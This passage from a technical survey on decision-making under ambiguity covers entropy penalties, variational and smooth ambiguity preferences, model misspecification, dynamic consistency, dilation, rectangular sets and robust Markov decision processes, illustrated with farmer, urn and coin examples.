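A designer could instead set a limit η on relative entropy and take the worst case over every distribution within that limit. With p = 1/2 as the reference, a limit of 0.057 allows p from about 1/3 to 2/3. The two crops then have the same worst-case value, 3.33, and a higher limit makes B the better choice.

For any one act, a binding limit on relative entropy gives the same worst-case distribution as some penalty weight, but the matching weight differs between acts. At the weight where the crops tie, the tilted distribution has a relative entropy of 0.110 for A and only 0.019 for B. A penalty allows larger departures from the reference model for the act that they harm more, whereas a limit allows the same departures for every act.

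A penalty also makes the choice depend on the size of the stakes. At t = 15 the farmer plants A. If every payoff doubles, the farmer plants B, because doubling the payoffs affects the choice in the same way as halving the penalty. Under a hard limit, doubling the payoffs doubles both guarantees, so the choice stays the same. If the designer only changes the units of utility, the penalty has to change in proportion. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, remarks that applied work uses the penalty because the mathematics is easier.

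### Setting the price

People have no direct intuition for how large a penalty per unit of relative entropy should be. A common way to choose it, developed by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, is to consider how easily data could distinguish the worst-case distribution from the reference model. The designer imagines a statistician who sees a record of a certain length and picks whichever of the two models makes it more likely. The *detection error probability* is the chance that the statistician picks wrongly, averaged over the case where the reference model is true and the case where the worst-case model is true. It is 1/2 if the models are identical and falls as they become more different.

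With 20 years of weather records, the farmer can calculate this for the crop that each price selects:

| Price t | Crop | Tilted p | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0.62 | 29% |
| 5 | B | 0.31 | 19% |
| 2 | B | 0.12 | 2% |

A designer who only wants protection from models that are hard to tell from the reference model with the available records might require an error rate of at least 10%, which allows t = 5 but not t = 2. Longer records would require a higher t. The method replaces the choice of t with the choice of an error rate, which is easier to think about but still left to the designer.

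Strzalecki calls this method heuristic and describes another, which infers the penalty weight from a person's choices. Someone who values a known 50–50 lottery between 10 and 0 at 5, but values crop A at 4.38 with a reference probability of 1/2, is applying a penalty weight of 20. The second method suits an economist who wants to describe people's behaviour, but it is less help to a designer deciding how cautious to be.

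The designer can also check whether the tilted distribution is plausible. Hansen and Sargent connect this with Good's view that the worst-case prior is a proposed prior, to be judged for plausibility. If the farmer finds an 88% chance of a dry year absurd, a penalty weight of 5 is too low for judging crop A. Like Wald's least favourable prior, though, the tilted distribution need not be what the agent believes.

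### The general family and its axioms

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found a family of criteria that includes both the priced objective and the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Its members value an act by

$$V(u)=\min_Q\;\{E_Q[u]+c(Q)\},$$

where the penalty c is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one distribution.

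| Penalty c(Q) | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 at P, infinite elsewhere | Expected utility |
| 0 inside a closed convex set, infinite outside | Maxmin expected utility |
| 0 if KL(Q, P) is at most η, infinite otherwise | Hard limit on relative entropy |
| t KL(Q, P) | Priced departures, or *multiplier preferences* |

These *variational preferences* satisfy all the axioms of the maxmin theorem, except that certainty independence holds only in a weaker form. Under the weaker form, if an agent prefers one act to another after mixing both with a constant act, the agent keeps that preference when a different constant act is mixed in the same proportion. The original axiom lets the proportion change too. Adding the same bonus in every state therefore doesn't change how a variational agent ranks acts, but doubling all payoffs may, as it does for the farmer with a price of 15.

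The axioms leave the shape of c open. Strzalecki shows that adding Savage's sure-thing principle determines it. If at least three mutually exclusive events matter to the agent, a variational agent satisfies that principle exactly when c is a price times relative entropy, with an infinite price for the Bayesian case. (With infinitely many states, the theorem also needs a continuity condition.)

None of these axioms involves relative entropy. The sure-thing principle and the variational axioms together imply that the agent ranks acts by E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. The weak independence axiom implies that adding a constant k to every payoff leaves the ranking unchanged. So for every k, there must be numbers a > 0 and b such that φ(x + k) = aφ(x) + b for all x. The only concave functions that satisfy this are straight lines and negative exponentials, and the negative exponential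 gives the entropy formula.

The farmer who penalises departures from a reference model is cautious but still obeys the sure-thing principle, which Wald's maximin farmer broke when a flood left both crops with the same payoff. He compares the crops by their averages of exp(−u/t), and the flood adds the same term to both averages, so it can't change their order.

Whether an agent that uses the penalty can make the typical choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn problem depends on what counts as a state. If the states are the colours of the drawn ball, the sure-thing principle rules out those choices, as it does for a Bayesian. If the states are the possible numbers of black balls, each bet has a known chance of winning in each state. A bet on red then has the same value in every state, but a bet on black doesn't, and the agent makes the typical choices if the expected numbers of black and yellow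 balls are equal under its reference model. The designer therefore has to decide which probabilities the agent trusts before using the penalty to protect against errors in the others.

### Doubt or risk aversion?

Under the entropy formula, an agent who penalises departures from P looks Bayesian, because ranking acts by V_t is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/t) under P. A farmer who chooses only among crops therefore acts like someone with no doubts about p = 1/2 and a more risk-averse utility function. As Strzalecki notes, no set of choices among such acts can distinguish between these two explanations.

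Lotteries with known odds can distinguish a Bayesian from an agent that penalises departures from a reference model. With t = 20, the penalising agent values crop A at 4.38 but values a fair-coin lottery with the same payoffs at 5. A Bayesian with p = 1/2 values both equally, however risk-averse. In Strzalecki's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. The penalising agent with a reference probability of 1/2 has the same preference for any finite t.

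When a problem contains only uncertain states, a designer can replace each payoff u with −exp(−u/t) and solve the robust problem as an ordinary Bayesian one with a fixed prior P. P stays the same when a new crop becomes available, unlike Wald's least favourable prior. The designer can also keep the true payoffs on record and apply the penalty weight t separately, whereas the earlier attempt to make the farmer cautious lowered one of crop A's payoffs.

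### Smooth ambiguity

The *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, already described for the two agronomists, uses a probability distribution μ over models and a curved function φ:

$$V(u)=\sum_Q \mu(Q)\,\varphi\big(E_Q[u]\big).$$

A concave φ penalises disagreement between models, and a straight line gives an ordinary Bayesian.

Hansen and Sargent point out that choosing φ(x) = −exp(−x/t) gives the entropy formula again, applied to the weights over models. The agent acts as if μ were a reference model for these weights, with a penalty of t per unit of relative entropy for departing from it. A farmer who trusts the agronomists equally plants A when t is large and switches to B near t = 3. At t = 1, B's value is 4.03 and A's is 3.64. As t approaches 0, A's value approaches 3 and B's approaches 3.6, which are the worst cases over the two agronomists. The limit is maxmin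 expected utility over the models to which μ gives positive weight, and the size of those weights no longer matters.

The smooth model is appealing because μ seems to describe what the agent believes and φ how cautious the agent is. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, test this separation. They call a set of distributions *relevant* if the agent always prefers an option that has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and no smaller closed convex set has this property. With the exponential φ and two models, the relevant set contains the two models and all mixtures of them, however cautious the agent is. With some other common choices of φ, more caution widens the set.

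In their example, three people each divide their wealth between consumption now and a risky asset. Each person considers two models and trusts them equally. The function φ has constant *relative* risk aversion.

| | Higher model probability of the good state | Curvature of φ | Relevant probabilities of the good state | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.75 | 2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 78% |
| Bob | 0.75 | 3 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 52% |
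| Chloe | 0.72 | 3 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 65% |

Bob and Ann have the same models and the same weights, but Bob acts on a wider range of probabilities, so one can't attribute all of the difference in their saving to caution. Chloe acts on the same range as Ann, so comparing those two does isolate caution. A designer who wants to adjust caution without changing the relevant set has a reason to prefer the exponential.

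### Bayesians with rising risk aversion

Adam instead starts with an ordinary Bayesian and asks whether greater risk aversion leads to the worst-case decision. The Bayesian has a loss L(x, s) for decision x in state s and minimises the expected value of exp(kL). Raising k gives large losses more weight. In the notation used here k is 1/t, so Adam's sequence corresponds to an agent whose penalty t on departures from the reference model falls to zero.

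The theorem says that the Bayesian's decision converges to the one that minimises the largest loss, whatever the prior, under four conditions:

- There are finitely many states.
- In each state the loss is a strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable function of the decision.
- The feasible decisions form a compact and convex set.
- The prior gives every state a positive probability.

In Adam's example, a central bank has an inflation target of 2. Its policy x produces inflation of either x or 3x, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. With equal probabilities, the ordinary Bayesian decision is x = 0.8. At k = 1 the decision is about 0.91, and at k = 10 it is about 0.99. The worst-case decision is x = 1, where the two possible losses are equal.

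Strict convexity matters because it ensures that only one decision has the best worst case. For example, a farmer who cannot randomise might have to choose between crop A, which pays 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and crop B, which pays 0 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. Both have a worst payoff of 0. However risk-averse the farmer becomes, the choice still depends on which kind of year is more likely under the prior.

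Adam shows that in problems that extend over time, the exponential must apply to the total discounted loss. If it applies to each period's loss separately, the decisions may not converge to the robust ones, because the state with the largest loss in one period need not be the state with the largest total. The correct objective can't be split into separate periods, so a decision in one period can change how much the agent cares about losses in another.

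The result gives the worst-case rule a Bayesian interpretation, but only in the limit. At any finite k the prior still affects the decision, and Adam notes that convergence is slower when the prior gives little weight to the worst state.

### When every model may be wrong

The smooth and maxmin farmers both assume that one of the agronomists, or some mixture of the two, is right. A government that sets climate policy using several climate models has less reason for such confidence. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) separate uncertainty about which model is right from the worry that none of them is. They call models with a scientific or other substantive motivation *structured* and all other distributions *unstructured*. The unstructured distributions form a "protective belt" around the structured ones, and nobody proposes them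 as theories.

With a set M of structured models and a price t, their main example values an act by

$$\min_Q\Big\{E_Q[u]+t\min_{m\in M}\mathrm{KL}(Q,m)\Big\}=\min_{m\in M}\Big\{-t\log E_m\big[e^{-u/t}\big]\Big\}.$$

Only departures outside M are penalised. Swapping the two minimisations and applying the entropy formula gives the right-hand side, so the designer only needs to calculate with the structured models.

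If M contains the two agronomists' models, with p at 0.4 and 0.7, the values are:

| Price t | Crop A | Crop B |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.51 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 3.24 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 2 |

Crop B ranks first at every penalty level, but the penalty can still affect a decision. A farmer with an infinite penalty on departures from the reference model would choose B over a sure 3.3, while a farmer with a penalty of 5 would take the sure 3.3.

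The top row is the maxmin rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent *misspecification neutral* if the agent weakly prefers one act to another whenever the first has at least as high an expected utility under every structured model. They prove that, within their family of criteria, these agents are exactly the maxmin ones. A maxmin agent fears disagreement among the models but acts as if the set were trustworthy. An agent with a finite penalty weight may choose an act that every model ranks lower. For instance, if the only structured model is p = 1/2, crop A has the higher expected payoff, but a farmer with a penalty weight of 5 plants B. On simple bets for the same prize, the agent still follows the models whenever they agree about which event is more likely.

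Their axioms adapt the two rankings of Gilboa and colleagues and keep the consistency and caution conditions that link them, but the objective ranking now has to satisfy only the weak independence axiom of variational preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) explain in the published version that this weakening is necessary because even the certainty independence axiom in the maxmin theorem would force the agent to be misspecification neutral.

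Two further axioms tie the preferences to the set M. The first requires the agent to be indifferent between two acts that give the same result with probability one under every structured model. The second requires that the distributions the agent takes at face value be the structured models and their mixtures. Unlike in the 1989 theorem, the designer supplies the set, and the axioms specify how the agent must use it.

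Hansen and Sargent's chapter allows separate penalty parameters, t₁ for changes in the weights on the models and t₂ for departures from each model. The agent first applies the entropy formula with t₂ within each model, then applies it again with t₁ across the models.

The two penalty parameters have different effects on the farmer who trusts the agronomists equally. With no doubts of either kind, the farmer plants A. Setting t₂ to 20 and leaving t₁ infinite gives B the lead, by 4.11 to 3.95, even though the farmer is not averse to the disagreement between the agronomists. If both parameters are 20, the two penalties combine into one on the joint distribution of models and weather. The farmer then acts as if there were a single model with p = 0.55, and the disagreement no longer affects the choice. Hansen and Sargent find equal parameters too restrictive for many problems.

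### When the size of the penalty does not matter

*You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) separates doubt about the prior from doubt about the model in a statistical problem. An official must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's average effect, and she doesn't know how well results in Pennsylvania represent the country. Adusumilli pairs every prior with the trial's assumed likelihood, which is the distribution of the data for each possible effect. He then adds every joint distribution within relative entropy K of this set.

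The entropy formula turns Alice's problem into Wald's, with exp(loss/t) in place of the loss, where t is the penalty weight that corresponds to K. The search for a least favourable prior accounts for doubt about the prior, while the exponential accounts for doubt about the likelihood by giving large losses more weight.

In large samples the best rule does not depend on K, although the least favourable prior does. For estimation, Alice should use the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable under the assumed likelihood. To minimise regret from approving or rejecting the drug, she should approve it if the estimated effect is positive. Adusumilli attributes this result to symmetry. The added distributions surround the reference evenly and the losses are symmetric, so the opponent could exploit a rule that broke the symmetry. The proof requires a smooth likelihood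 and, for estimation, a bounded loss.

Adusumilli concludes that fear of misspecification can't by itself justify the common practice in applied economics of replacing maximum likelihood with a less efficient method. But this conclusion depends on how the designer describes the misspecification. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues consider a policy maker who knows a bound on the difference between the two populations. A randomised rule gives this policy maker lower worst-case regret than adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive.

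Adusumilli objects that a bound on the difference between populations depends on how one measures that difference, and that the same bound may give different protection at different values of the effect. These are good reasons not to invent a bound. But a designer who knows one has information about the direction and size of the error that a penalty on relative entropy does not use.

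## Updating and planning with sets of priors, 1993 to 2026

A Bayesian farmer plants the same crop whether they decide in advance what to plant after each possible forecast or wait for the forecast before deciding. A farmer with a set of priors may plant different crops in the two cases, because the plan with the highest worst-case expected payoff beforehand may no longer have the highest once the forecast arrives.

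Suppose the farmer allows every probability p of a dry year from 0.1 to 0.9 and doesn't randomise. The farmer can plant crop A, crop B or the greenhouse crop, which pays 4 in any year. The forecast is right 80% of the time. Planting A after "wet" and B after "dry" pays 8.4 on average in a wet year and 4.8 in a dry one. This plan's expected payoff is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 5.16, and every other plan has a lower minimum.

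If the forecast is "wet", applying Bayes' theorem to each prior gives posteriors from about 0.03 to 0.69. Crop A then guarantees only 3.08, so the farmer prefers the greenhouse crop. If the forecast is "dry", the posteriors run from 0.31 to 0.97 and crop B guarantees 3.23, so the farmer again prefers the greenhouse crop. The farmer therefore abandons the plan whatever the forecast, and gets 4 instead of a guaranteed average of 5.16.

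### Worst case over plans, or after each observation

The farmer has used two different objectives. The *advance criterion* is ordinary Gamma-minimax, which picks a whole decision rule by its worst expected payoff over the set Π of priors. The *conditional criterion* waits for the observation z, updates every prior, and picks an act by its worst posterior expected payoff:

$$\max_a\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid z)\,u(a,\theta).$$

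The two criteria agree when there is one prior, but with several they differ in how Nature can choose among them. Under the advance criterion, Nature must choose one p for both forecasts. Under the conditional criterion, it can choose p = 0.9 after "wet", to hurt crop A, and p = 0.1 after "dry", to hurt crop B.

The two criteria sometimes agree. With the agronomists' range of 0.4 to 0.7, the farmer follows the forecast under both, since that is best for every p in the range. The criteria start to disagree when the set of priors is wide relative to the information in the data.

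Augustin gives the extreme case, in which the set contains every prior. An imperfect forecast leaves this set unchanged, so a conditional farmer learns nothing from it. If only crops A and B are available and randomising is allowed, that farmer keeps to Wald's mixture after every forecast and guarantees 4.29, instead of the 5.37 available under the advance criterion. Augustin's warning is for robust Bayesians and followers of Walley, who often treat updating every prior as the obvious way to reach a decision. Updating every prior may be a good way to describe the evidence in the data and still produce a decision rule with a needlessly poor guarantee.

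### Dilation

Updating can also make a precise probability vague. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. An event's range of probabilities dilates if it widens no matter what the agent observes.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent. You hear only whether the two coins match. Before the report, the fair coin has a probability of exactly 1/2 of showing heads. The chance of a match is also 1/2 whatever q is, and the chance that both coins show heads is q/2. So

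$$P(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{q/2}{1/2}=q,\qquad P(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{no match})=1-q.$$

Either report turns the precise 1/2 into the full range from 0 to 1.

The update is unremarkable for any particular q, since the two posteriors average to 1/2. Someone who knew that the second coin nearly always lands heads would learn a lot about the fair coin from hearing "match". Without knowing q, they can't tell whether this evidence favors heads or tails, so the wide range seems a defensible description of their evidence.

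The difficulty comes when the agent has to choose between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin shows heads. Before the report, the bet is worth 5, so the agent takes it. After either report, the bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so a conditional agent takes the 4. Looking ahead, the agent would give up as much as 1 to avoid hearing the report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a result of Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. A Bayesian can't expect to lose from free information, because they can always ignore it. The conditional agent could also ignore the report, but after hearing it, the agent prefers the sure 4.

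### When the conditional criterion changes the priors

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when a decision maker can legitimately judge acts after seeing the data. In his example, an official is deciding whether to adopt a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the official's own population may differ from that by up to 1, so it lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The official also believes that the effect is zero on average. So if the average effect in the good case is t, it must be −t in the bad case, and t can be anything from 1 to 3.

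The official receives a signal that indicates whether the case is good or bad, with accuracy p. Here p is at least 1/2 and no longer refers to dry years. The loss is minus the policy's effect if the official adopts it and 0 if the official rejects it.

Consider the rule of always adopting. Judged in advance, its expected loss is 0 under every prior in the set, so its worst case is 0. Judged after an unfavourable signal, the expected effect is −(2p − 1)t. The worst value of t is 3, which gives a loss of 3(2p − 1). After a favourable signal, the expected effect is (2p − 1)t. The worst t is now 1, and the loss is −(2p − 1). The two signals are equally likely, so the average of these worst cases is

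$$\tfrac12\cdot 3(2p-1)-\tfrac12(2p-1)=2p-1.$$

This is 0 with an uninformative signal, as it was in advance. It is 0.6 with a signal that is 80% accurate and 1 with a perfect signal. The policy has not changed, and the rule ignores the signal, yet its value depends on the signal's accuracy.

An official who can respond to the signal would adopt the policy only after a favourable one under either criterion. The disagreement affects the decision if the official has to make the same choice whatever the signal. Always adopting and always rejecting then tie when evaluated in advance, but the conditional criterion ranks always rejecting strictly higher whenever p exceeds 1/2.

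The discrepancy arises because t = 3 and t = 1 come from different priors. Averaging the two worst posteriors gives a distribution whose mean effect is −(2p − 1), although the official had excluded every mean except zero. Lim requires that the posteriors, averaged over the observations in every possible combination, give back exactly the original set. He calls this *Aumann plausibility*. A single prior equals the average of its posteriors, and Aumann plausibility extends this property to sets.

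His theorem says which sets qualify. It assumes that the set is closed and convex, that the space of states is compact, and that all the priors predict the same distribution of data. Sort the states into groups that the data can't tell apart, such as the effects between 1 and 3 in the example. The set meets the requirement exactly when:

- every prior gives each group the same probability, and
- the designer can list the permitted distributions within each group separately, so that every combination of them belongs to the set.

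The official's set fails the second condition because the zero-mean belief ties the distribution in the good case to the one in the bad case. The coins also fail it, because a single number, q, determines both the chance of heads given a match and the chance of heads given no match.

Even for a set that qualifies, the conditional criterion can be more cautious than the advance one, because Nature may choose a different distribution within a group after each observation. Lim accepts this extra caution because no data could reveal the difference, but rejects beliefs about the state that the designer had ruled out.

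The condition is strict. The forecast has different odds in wet and dry years, so each state forms its own group, and the only qualifying sets contain a single prior. By Lim's argument, a farmer who is unsure of p should therefore use the advance criterion. The condition suits problems where some question cannot be answered however much data arrives. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) study such a problem in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*. They choose a path for a central bank's interest rate when the data leave some of the economy's responses undetermined, and one of their rules minimises the worst posterior expected loss over all the responses that fit the data.

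A designer who starts from a reference model can also meet the condition by limiting the relative entropy of the distribution within each group while keeping the groups' probabilities fixed. A single limit around the whole prior generally doesn't meet it, because it lets those probabilities vary. The same is true of contamination.

### Rectangular sets

One can also enlarge the set of priors until the two criteria agree. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) showed that they agree when the set is *rectangular*, meaning that Nature can choose separately at each step. A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next observation with a posterior from any member after each possible observation.

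Their theorem starts from preferences at every point in an event tree. At each point the agent satisfies the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler, and the preferences at different points are dynamically consistent. (The remaining axioms concern known risks, the irrelevance of branches that can no longer occur, and the exclusion of events with probability zero.) These axioms hold if and only if the agent maximises worst-case expected utility over a closed, convex, rectangular set and updates each prior in it by Bayes' theorem. The value of a plan h then follows a recursion,

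$$V_t(h)=u(h_t)+\beta\,\min_{m}\,E_m\big[V_{t+1}(h)\big],$$

where u(h_t) is the utility received at time t, β is the discount factor, and m ranges over the permitted distributions for the next step only. The agent can solve the problem backwards from the end, as a Bayesian can.

Every set of priors is contained in a smallest rectangular set, which a designer can always use instead. Ellsberg's three-colour urn illustrates the drawback of doing so. Suppose the probability of black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before learning its exact colour.

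| Bet | Lowest chance of winning, original set | After hearing "not yellow" | Smallest rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

With the original set, the agent prefers "black or yellow" in advance, as most people do. After hearing "not yellow", the agent prefers the other bet, and after hearing "yellow", both bets win. The rectangular set removes the inconsistency by reversing the advance choice, so the agent no longer makes the choice the set of priors was meant to explain. This larger set also lets the probability of red range from 1/5 to 5/9, even though everyone knows that a third of the balls are red.

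The farmer's range of 0.1 to 0.9 has the same problem. The smallest rectangular set around it includes a distribution under which a dry year has a 69% chance after "wet" and a 31% chance after "dry". Under that distribution the forecast is wrong more often than right, although the designer specified a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Lim shows that a rule optimal under the conditional criterion is also optimal in advance for the rectangular set. So a farmer who switches to the greenhouse crop after either forecast acts like one who never trusted the forecast's record.

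Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the problem with the urn but think it is a special case. Many economic models naturally start from uncertainty about the next step. For example, a quantity may rise or fall by one unit each period, and the probability of a rise may change each time but stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The set of distributions built from such steps is already rectangular, so the designer gives up nothing by requiring rectangularity.

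They also separate the models an agent thinks possible from the priors that represent its choices. A relative-entropy neighbourhood around a whole reference process isn't rectangular. The agent may regard exactly the models in that neighbourhood as possible and still choose by the larger rectangular set, which also reflects its decision to reason backwards. The reply is coherent, but if a designer specified the neighbourhood to limit how far the agent distrusts the reference process, the agent will still guard against processes outside it.

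Rectangularity also depends on what the agent learns first. If the urn's owner announced whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. A designer therefore needs to specify the order of the observations to check a set for consistency.

Backward reasoning also restricts other kinds of caution. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) show that in problems of consumption over time, recursive preferences that satisfy a standard monotonicity condition must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that an agent's aversion to ambiguity doesn't change when every payoff rises by the same amount. If the agent is also averse to uncertainty in the usual sense of preferring mixtures, its preferences must be a recursive version of variational preferences. The farmer who used the function −1/x and changed crops when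 every payoff rose by 10 therefore has no recursive counterpart that satisfies the monotonicity condition.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers arrived at rectangularity from the computational side. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent repeatedly observes a state s, chooses an act a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for the case in which those probabilities are known only to lie in a set 𝒫(s, a). If Nature may choose from the set for each state and act separately, the best guaranteed value satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

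$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Here γ is a discount factor below 1. Computing the right-hand side with any initial guess for V gives the next guess, and repeating this step converges to the solution, as it does for an ordinary Markov decision process. The only extra work is the inner minimisation, which is a linear programme when linear inequalities describe the set.

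Suppose a pump earns 10 a year at full power but has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 of breaking down permanently each year. At low power it earns 3 and never breaks. With γ = 0.9, low power is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Full power is worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), about 35.7, to an operator who is sure the breakdown probability is 0.2. At a probability of 0.3 it is worth only 27, so a robust operator uses low power. Switching to full power for a single year doesn't help, since in the worst case that is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 30 = 28.9.

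The equation is wrong if the uncertain quantities are linked. Suppose an unknown wind delays a ship by w hours on the way out and by 4 − w hours on the way back, where w is between 0 and 4. The total delay is always 4 hours, but a rectangular model allows a different w for each leg, so its worst case is 8 hours. If the designer keeps the link, the worst case no longer splits into steps. In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed that without rectangularity, even computing the guarantee of a given policy is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every such problem unless P equals NP. They also identified an intermediate case in which the uncertain quantities vary independently between states but can be linked across the acts available in each state. This case remains tractable, though the best policy may have to randomise.

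Designers therefore often choose rectangular sets for convenience, whether or not the uncertainty has that form. The resulting guarantee still holds for every model in the original set, but it may be much lower than necessary.

### Keeping the plan

A designer who wants to keep the original set of priors and its best guarantee can have the agent commit to the plan. The farmer, for example, could sign a contract to plant the crop the plan assigns to each forecast. Lim treats the advance criterion as the benchmark because it changes neither the priors nor the statistical model, but something has to enforce it. Lim and Park mention cases where a plan is abandoned, such as a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that passed, and economists who register an analysis in advance and drop it when the estimates are too noisy.

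In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed instead that the agent apply Bayes' theorem to only some of the priors, selected so that the act it had planned is still the best one. The farmer who had planned to follow the forecast could keep only the values of p from 0.25 to 0.8. Crop A then guarantees 5 after "wet", and crop B guarantees about 4.29 after "dry", so both beat the greenhouse crop's 4.

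This preserves Ellsberg's choices as well as dynamic consistency. The price is that the observation no longer determines what the agent concludes from it. The retained priors depend on the plan and on which other plans were available. A farmer who receives the same forecast after making a different plan may keep different priors and plant a different crop. (Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory of learning agents, carries forward the value that the plan would have had under the observations that did not occur.)

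### What a minimax rule has to believe

The problem is more acute for Wald's criterion and minimax regret, which involve no beliefs to update. Lim and Park supply beliefs by updating the least favourable prior. They prove that the act a minimax rule prescribes after an observation is optimal under the posterior of any least favourable prior, except possibly for observations to which that prior gives probability zero. The proof is the one for an ordinary Bayes rule, but their use of it is new. Lim and Park doubt that anybody would carry out the rule if nobody who had seen the data could believe that posterior.

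The econometrician Jörg Stoye gives an example in which independent coin tosses assign 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment, and by chance 1,000 receive the old one. The observed success rates are 0.55 for the old treatment and 0.99 for the new one. In this design, the rule with the lowest worst-case regret selects the treatment whose successes exceed half its number of patients by the larger amount. The old treatment has 550 successes, 50 more than half of 1,000, and the new one has 99, 49 more than half of 100, so the rule selects the old treatment.

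Every least favourable prior in this problem puts all its probability on states where the two success rates differ by about 0.023, so every posterior does too, whatever the data. The estimated difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. To defend the rule after seeing these results, a doctor would have to be certain that the true difference is more than 20 standard errors from the estimate.

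Fair coins would almost never produce so uneven a split, so the example alone isn't a strong reason to avoid the rule. Lim and Park also found milder conflicts in a real experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home, then recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up, compared with 1 of the 16 others. A one-sided test supports giving the information (p = 0.041), but a planner following the minimax regret rule would withhold it. This conflict occurred in 18 subgroups, with the test significant at the 5% level in two and at the 10% level in the others. Lim and Park searched many overlapping subgroups, so these tests are weak evidence that the information worked there, but they do show that the conflict arises with ordinary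 data.

Their own remedy is to build the objective from the judgements that the agent will make after the data. The designer specifies a distribution μ over observations and, for each observation z, a set Q_z of distributions over the states. The agent then solves

$$\max_\delta\ \sum_z \mu(z)\,\min_{\pi\in Q_z}\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,u(\delta(z),\theta),$$

or the corresponding problem with regret. As in the Bayesian case, the best plan consists of the best act after each observation.

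Three axioms characterise the payoff version. First, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian about bets on the data alone. Second, when two rules differ only after one observation, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what they prescribe after other observations. Third, after each observation the agent satisfies the maxmin axioms. The second axiom is the sure-thing principle restricted to data, so the agent can still make Ellsberg's choices about the states.

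The sets Q_z needn't come from priors. The economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme could base μ on earlier studies and use a confidence interval for Q_z. In the Saudi experiment, minimising the largest regret over a confidence interval centred on the estimate means giving the information whenever the estimated effect is positive. This rule matches the test in all 18 subgroups. If the agent can choose separately after each observation, μ doesn't affect the choice.

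The freedom to choose each Q_z is also a weakness. If the farmer uses the posteriors derived from the 0.1-to-0.9 range, the best plan is the greenhouse crop from the start. This plan is consistent but gives up the guarantee of 5.16. Lim's objection to the conditional criterion also applies here if the designer began with a definite set of priors, because the sets Q_z may bring in beliefs from outside it. A designer who never had such a set loses nothing that Lim's condition is meant to protect.

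### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat the dynamic problems as a reason to deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argue that if those choices are rational, then so are avoiding information and letting irrelevant sunk costs affect decisions, which most economists would call absurd. The bet on the fair coin is an example of avoiding information. Plan-dependent updating can lead to something like the sunk-cost behavior, because the alternatives an agent has given up can affect what it chooses even when its information and current options are the same.

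Siniscalchi (2009) replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that the refusal reflects a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment. The agent with the two coins wants to take the bet but foresees that after either report it will take the sure 4 instead, so it avoids the report to commit itself to the bet. If it could place an irrevocable bet first, it would have no reason to avoid the report.

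So the refusal is sensible for an agent that expects to change its mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can still object to the change of mind itself, since the agent knows beforehand that either report will lead it to reject a bet it now prefers. An agent with a rectangular set of priors never changes its mind in this way, but in the coin example it would decline the bet from the start, and so would treat a fair coin as if its chance of heads were unknown.

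The strength of the charge depends on the set of priors. Lim proves that if the set meets his condition and the experiments do not distinguish states within the designer's groups, a more informative experiment never has a lower value under the conditional criterion, whether or not the agent may randomise. An agent with such a set therefore has no reason to turn down free information from these experiments.

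## Building the set of distributions from data, 2010s to 2026

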